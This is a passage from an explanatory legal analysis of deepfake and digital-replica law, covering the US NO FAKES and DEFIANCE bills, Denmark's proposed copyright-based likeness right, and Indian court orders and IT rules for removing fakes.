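But that last protection applies only when a platform reasonably believes that the material isn't a digital replica. It doesn't cover a platform that knows a video is a replica but reasonably believes it is satire. A moderator reviewing an AI video of a senator in a clown suit would easily recognize it as a replica, so the company would face the full fixed sum if a court later decided it wasn't satire. Extending the protection to reasonable mistakes about the exclusions would remove much of the pressure that Bos describes. Some platforms might then call everything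 satire, but they would have to convince a court that the belief was reasonable, and they would still owe actual damages if they were wrong.

Bos's other complaint, that the counter-notice is "unworkable", also has some merit. The complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader has to visit a notary. An anonymous satirist would have to give his name and address to the politician he mocked. The sponsors added the counter-notice in May 2026 to protect speech, and it is better than having none, but many people with a lawful video would probably give up rather than file one.

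The penalty for false notices is a stronger safeguard than anything in the Take It Down Act. A celebrity's lawyer who sends 100 notices without considering parody could owe $2.5 million. But the penalty only works if uploaders sue, and it also applies to victims. A woman who carelessly reports a parody could owe $25,000, five times the fixed sum for someone who posts one fake of her. She would not be liable if she had honestly considered whether the video was a parody, even if she got it wrong.

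Complete Music Update (2026) reports EFF's argument that the bill "could also undermine the rights of the people it is supposed to protect", because a film studio or record label could end up with a licence to a performer's likeness. Under the bill, a licensee that acquires the power to authorise replicas becomes a "right holder" and can sue in its own name. A young singer might sign away control of her voice for 10 years to get her first contract, and could then need the label's permission to use a replica of her own voice. The sponsors respond that she must sign the licence herself and that it must describe the uses. This warns her but gives her little bargaining power. SAG-AFTRA's support is good evidence that unionised actors expect to benefit, but weaker evidence about performers without a union.

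### Cruz's objection

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, asking whether the bill could cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares on social media, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. He told Blackburn that he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object".

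Blackburn replied that the bill wouldn't threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" because it had been through hearings and committee votes.

Cruz's examples are harder to classify than Coons's answer suggests. An AI video in The Onion would very likely qualify as satire, but judges might disagree about whether a president's AI video of an opponent saying something humiliating is commentary or deception. The bill leaves that decision to the courts, though in practice platforms would make it first.

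The objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way, which takes floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. A companion bill in the House of Representatives was still waiting for committee action in June, according to Donaldson. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the bill also never passed. Any bill that hasn't passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

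### The gap that DEFIANCE would fill

Since October 2022, section 6851 of Title 15 of the US Code has let people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant disclosed the image without her consent, and that he knew she hadn't consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and may ask to use a pseudonym.

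Victims of deepfakes face a difficulty because the definition of who can sue refers to someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image. When a man uses a nudification tool on a photograph of a clothed woman, the software invents the naked body. She could argue that her body appears in part because her face does. He could answer that the naked parts aren't hers, so the image doesn't show her intimate parts. She may therefore lose a claim that would have succeeded if the nude image were real.

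The DEFIANCE Act (the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act) would remove this problem by adding sexual deepfakes to section 6851. It would cover only images that look authentic to a reasonable person, much as the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions do. A victim could sue anyone who made or kept such an image intending to share it, or who knowingly shared it or asked for it. She would have to prove that the defendant knew she hadn't consented, or recklessly disregarded whether she had.

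Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge. Suppose a man finds a nude of a classmate on a website that advertises fakes and forwards it without asking where it came from. He might truthfully testify that nobody told him she objected, but a jury could find him reckless because he ignored an obvious reason to suspect that she did.

The fixed award under the DEFIANCE Act would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could win it without the perpetrator first being convicted of a crime, which the Take It Down Act requires for restitution. But she might still have trouble collecting the money.

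The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok. It had passed an earlier version the same way in 2024, but that bill lapsed because the House never voted on it. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Republican, sponsored the new House version. Both houses must pass the same text before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

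### A parody song

Suppose a comedian clones a country star's voice, posts a song in which she seems to boast about her ticket prices, and labels it as AI-made. The DEFIANCE Act wouldn't apply because it covers only sexual images.

Under the NO FAKES Act the song is a replica, and he knows that she didn't authorise it. The label doesn't help him, except perhaps as evidence that he was really joking. His defence that the song is a bona fide parody looks strong because she is the target of the joke. If he had used her voice to sing an ordinary love song because listeners like her voice, he would probably lose and owe at least $5,000.

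His song might still be taken down in the meantime. If the star sends a notice, the platform will probably remove it at once. To get it restored, he has to find a notary, send a counter-notice, and wait at least 14 days, by which time her tour may be over. If she sues on day 13, the song stays down. He could claim $25,000 from her if he can show that she never considered whether it was a parody, but her lawyer's note of a five-minute discussion about the point might be enough to defeat his claim.

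### A fake nude

Suppose someone posts a realistic fake nude of a nurse. She could recover at least $5,000 from the poster under NO FAKES, compared with $150,000 under DEFIANCE. NO FAKES would also let her use a subpoena procedure to identify the poster. She would rely first on DEFIANCE and use NO FAKES mainly against the platform if it ignored her notice, because DEFIANCE has no removal procedure. The Take It Down Act, with its 48-hour deadline, would still be the quickest way to get the picture removed.

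NO FAKES would help most with pictures that DEFIANCE doesn't cover. For example, an AI picture that puts a woman in a bikini would count as a replica of her. A claim under NO FAKES would have helped the women whose photographs Grok altered, but the bill would apply only to conduct after it became law. The poster could try to argue that the picture is satire, since a bikini isn't sexually explicit conduct, but finding it funny would not be enough.

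If he instead sent the fake nude to one friend and never posted it, NO FAKES might not apply, because it covers making replicas available to the public. Section 6851 defines disclosure to include transferring an image, and DEFIANCE would extend that definition to the fake.

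## Law outside the United States: Denmark and India

In American lawsuits, the victim usually has to prove she didn't consent, and a judge normally hears from the other side before issuing a lasting order. Denmark plans to require whoever publishes a fake to prove they had consent. Indian judges often order platforms to remove fakes before hearing from the people who posted them.

### A Danish right that has not taken effect

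Denmark made international headlines in summer 2025 by announcing that it would use copyright law to protect people's faces and voices, according to Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (2026). Nine parties had agreed on the plan that June. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, first expected the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. The date then moved to 1 July, but IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described the law as a draft on 1 June. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October and hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Because the law is not yet in force, no victim has used the new right.

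The ministry's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission for comment, explains in detail how the right would work. The October bill may differ on some points.

### What a Danish victim would have to show

Section 73a of the draft forbids making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. It covers appearance, voice and movements, and a voice alone is enough if people would recognise it. The right belongs to everyone, including foreigners, and lasts for 50 years after death. The ban applies regardless of the publisher's intentions or whether they made money.

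"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with a real recording. The ministry's notes give examples. A fake that shows someone with neon green skin and pink eyes probably isn't covered, but one with discreet fangs or elven ears might still be. A digital portrait that looks like a painting isn't covered. Showing a fake at a private party is allowed because that doesn't make it available to the public.

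"Digitally generated" covers ordinary editing software as well as AI, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which was used. She might still have to show that the recording is an imitation. If the publisher says it is genuine, she faces the same detection problems as an American plaintiff.

Danish law would differ most on consent. Under the notes, the person who publishes the imitation must prove consent. Consent has to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time, though this doesn't make earlier publication unlawful. If the consent was part of a contract, contract law determines the consequences for the person who withdraws it.

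A Danish teacher might let a language school record her voice and later hear a clone of it in the school's online lessons. If the school can't find the contract, the two sides remember its terms differently, and a court can't decide whom to believe, the school loses under Danish law. The teacher would lose under the American NO FAKES bill, because she would have to prove that she hadn't authorised the clone.

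### Satire, and the trouble with labels

Section 73a doesn't apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the October bill keeps both the exemption and its limit.

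The ministry says supposed satire could still be unlawful, for example a realistic fake of a police chief urging people to take the law into their own hands, or of a well-known person telling the public to make large financial transactions. It doesn't matter whether the publisher knew the clip was misleading. Politicians have to tolerate more than private people. The joke in a video should be clear from both the picture and the sound, because many people watch social media clips on mute.

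Someone turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that such a clip can feel like a serious violation even if it ends with the word "satire" or appears on a satire page. Under the draft, a clip labeled only at the end would be a close case, because a viewer who stops halfway never sees the label. Stampe expects the line to be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

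A parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* passed on a worry from Justitia, a Danish think tank, that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation" and that the limit could therefore create doubt about satire and criticism of the powerful. The draft's notes do define the word, but broadly, as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to danger or harm. An invented speech is untrue by nature, so whether it counts as misinformation would depend almost entirely on how serious the danger is.

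Labels cause the opposite problem. The notes assume that a clear "AI-generated" label makes confusion less likely, which may take a clip outside the right altogether. Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission noticed this problem. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, so someone who obeys that rule might escape the Danish one. A man who posts a humiliating fake of his ex-wife with a prominent label could argue that nobody would mistake it for her. If a stranger then reposts the clip with the label cropped out, the stranger, rather than the man, would be breaking Danish law. Under NO FAKES, the man's label would not be a defence.

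### How removal works under the Digital Services Act

The main purpose of the Danish right is to make platforms remove things. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't itself define which content is illegal. It leaves that to other EU laws and to national law, and sets out what platforms must do once someone reports illegal content:

1. The victim sends a notice under Article 16. It gives the exact location of the material, her name and email address, a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate, and a substantiated explanation of why the material is illegal.
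2. The platform confirms receipt and makes a decision in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". There is no fixed deadline like the 48 hours of the Take It Down Act.
3. If the notice makes the illegality clear to a careful reader without a detailed legal examination, the platform counts as knowing about it. It then has to act quickly or lose its protection from liability.
4. If the platform removes the post, it gives the uploader its reasons. On all but the smallest platforms, either side can use a free internal complaints procedure and then go to an independent dispute body.

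The third step is the reason for creating a new right. Now, a Danish victim of a non-sexual fake might have to explain why the clip is defamatory, or why it is an "improper" manipulation under the criminal code, and a moderator in another country can easily decide that this is too complicated. With Section 73a in force, she could explain just that the clip is a realistic imitation of her and that she didn't consent. The platform would still have to consider whether the clip is satire.

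Karttunen points out that the very large platforms would have to block the material only within Denmark. If a woman in Copenhagen wins her case, her colleagues in Malmö, Sweden, could still watch the clip unless Swedish law also forbids it.

Performers would get more protection than other people. A separate Section 65a would protect their performances against realistic imitation and apply the EU copyright rules for sites that host uploads, which require a site to try to keep known infringing material from being uploaded again. The Commission objected that this would create a new duty to filter uploads. The right ordinary people would have under Section 73a imposes no such duty on sites, so a person would have to report each new copy.

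### What money a Danish victim could claim

There is no fixed award. If someone intentionally or carelessly publishes an imitation of a performer's performance, the performer could claim reasonable payment for the use, as well as compensation for further losses and for non-material harm such as distress. The draft doesn't extend this provision to Section 73a, so everyone else would rely on ordinary civil law. They would have to show a loss or persuade the court that the violation itself deserves compensation. Danish judges already have some room to award compensation for the violation itself. According to the draft, they have recognised that both famous and private people can be entitled to compensation when someone unlawfully publishes a picture of them.

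A court could also order the imitation removed from the platform where it appears, normally at the infringer's expense. Violating Section 73a wouldn't be a crime.

Until the bill passes, victims have to use existing law. Section 264e of the Danish criminal code makes it a crime to share material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance, or to unjustifiably produce sexual material of this kind, even if nobody shares it. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. The victim generally has to bring the case herself, although the public prosecutor can sometimes do so at her request. Marketing law forbids using people's pictures in advertising without their consent.

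Karttunen notes that some experts therefore think the new right adds little and that Denmark should focus on enforcement. That seems too pessimistic about non-sexual fakes of private people, which the existing laws handle least well. A stronger criticism is that the right doesn't belong in copyright law. The Commission invited Denmark to consider other instruments, and Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, wants a general personality right instead. Copyright exists to encourage creative work that people can license and sell, and a face isn't a creative work. Denmark concedes in its notes that the new right isn't really copyright. The ministry answers that the Copyright Act already governs much of the material that people use to make imitations. For a victim, the choice of statute matters less than whether a platform's moderators recognise the right when she cites it.

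### How an Indian court makes an order against unknown people

India has no statute on personality rights. Judges have built them from the constitutional right to privacy, trademark-like claims and performers' rights. The first widely noticed order to deal with AI came in September 2023, when the actor Anil Kapoor went to the Delhi High Court. He complained of unauthorised merchandise and ringtones, websites registered in his name, and people who used AI to alter his image. Justice Prathiba Singh ordered an immediate stop to commercial use of his name, voice, image and catchphrase, "jhakaas".

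Such a case goes roughly like this:

1. The plaintiff sues the sellers and websites he can identify, along with unknown defendants under the name John Doe or its Indian equivalent, Ashok Kumar. He adds platforms and domain registrars, often only so that the order will bind them.
2. He files a list of web addresses with screenshots, evidence of his fame, and a sworn statement that he didn't authorise the material.
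3. The judge asks whether he has a good case on first impression, whether refusing the order would hurt him more than granting it would hurt the defendants, and whether money could repair the harm later. An earlier Delhi decision, *Titan Industries v. Ramkumar Jewellers* (2012), requires little more than an enforceable right in his identity and that people can identify him. He needn't prove that anyone was deceived.
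4. Defendants are normally entitled to notice first. The judge can dispense with it if the delay would defeat the purpose of the order, but has to record the reasons.
5. The plaintiff then has to send the papers to the defendants he can reach. Any of them can ask the judge to cancel the order, and the judge generally must cancel it if the plaintiff knowingly misled the court on an important point.

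At this stage nobody has proved that AI made the clips, and usually nobody has tried to. A judge who has seen a film star apparently selling a miracle cure, and has read the star's sworn denial, doesn't really need an expert.

The court gives orders directly to platforms. In September 2025 it protected the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan on consecutive days. In her case, it ordered Google to take down the listed web addresses within 72 hours and to hand over the account details it held for the uploaders. It also told two government departments to have internet providers block the addresses. The Bombay High Court had already protected the singer Arijit Singh in 2024 against companies offering AI versions of his voice.

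### Removal without a court

Court orders matter so much in India because of the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. Under that ruling, a platform that fails to remove unlawful content generally loses its legal protection only if it has ignored a court order or a government notification. Ignoring a private complaint isn't normally enough.

An exception in India's IT rules helps people who aren't famous by letting them complain directly to a platform about material that shows them nude or in a sexual act, or that impersonates them, including "artificially morphed images". The 2021 rules gave platforms 24 hours to act on these complaints and 36 hours to obey a court or government order. Amendments in February 2026 cut these periods to two and three hours. The amendments also require platforms that offer AI tools to label realistic synthetic material and embed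 a provenance record in it, and require large social networks to ask uploaders whether AI made what they are posting. The government has changed these rules several times, so a complainant should check the current text.

If the platform refuses, she can appeal online for free to a government-appointed committee. This is a far more realistic route than a lawsuit for a student depicted in a fake nude. It is weaker against a fake that is neither sexual nor presented as coming from her, such as an AI song in a voice like hers.

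In 2021 the Delhi High Court also ruled for a private person, an anonymous woman whose ordinary Facebook and Instagram photographs had appeared on a pornographic site. It ordered search engines to remove the photographs from their results and to look for identical copies. The pictures were real, but the same reasoning would help a deepfake victim. But the personality-rights orders have gone overwhelmingly to film stars, singers and other public figures.

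It is hard to establish how much of the removed material is uploaded again after these orders. An order usually covers the web addresses the plaintiff listed, and a new upload has a new address. Many orders let the plaintiff report further copies to the platform or return to court to add them, so a star needs staff to keep searching for new copies.

### The objections to Indian orders

The most obvious problem is cost. A suit in the Delhi High Court must generally be for more than 20 million rupees, court fees rise with the sum claimed, and the plaintiff needs lawyers who can quickly prepare a long list of links. Smaller claims go to lower courts. Arguably, most people don't need to sue if the complaint procedure works, but that procedure leaves out much of what the stars' court orders cover.

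Lawyers are more troubled by the lack of a hearing. An anonymous uploader may learn about the case only when his video disappears, and few will hire a lawyer to get a clip back, so an interim order can end the dispute permanently. In 2024 India's Supreme Court overturned an early order against a Bloomberg news article and warned that such orders can suppress a publication permanently before anyone has proved anything against it. Defenders of the personality-rights orders reply that people can lose their savings to a fake endorsement within days, and that a defendant with a good defense can still come to court.

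The Delhi court has become more cautious. In December 2025, when the former cricketer Sunil Gavaskar sued, the court told the platforms to first treat his suit as a complaint under the IT rules and decide on it. This gives platforms a chance to separate impersonation from commentary before a judge intervenes.

In India, the Kapoor order accepts that satire, parody and genuine criticism of famous people are lawful, and another Delhi decision that year, *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus Funware*, protects the use of celebrities' names and images in news, art and parody. These protections are hard to apply when a plaintiff submits a list of several hundred links. If one of them is a comedian's sketch, the comedian isn't in court to point it out, and the judge may not watch every clip. If courts required plaintiffs to mark which links are endorsements, which are sexual and which are jokes, a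 film star's lawyers could do this in a few hours.
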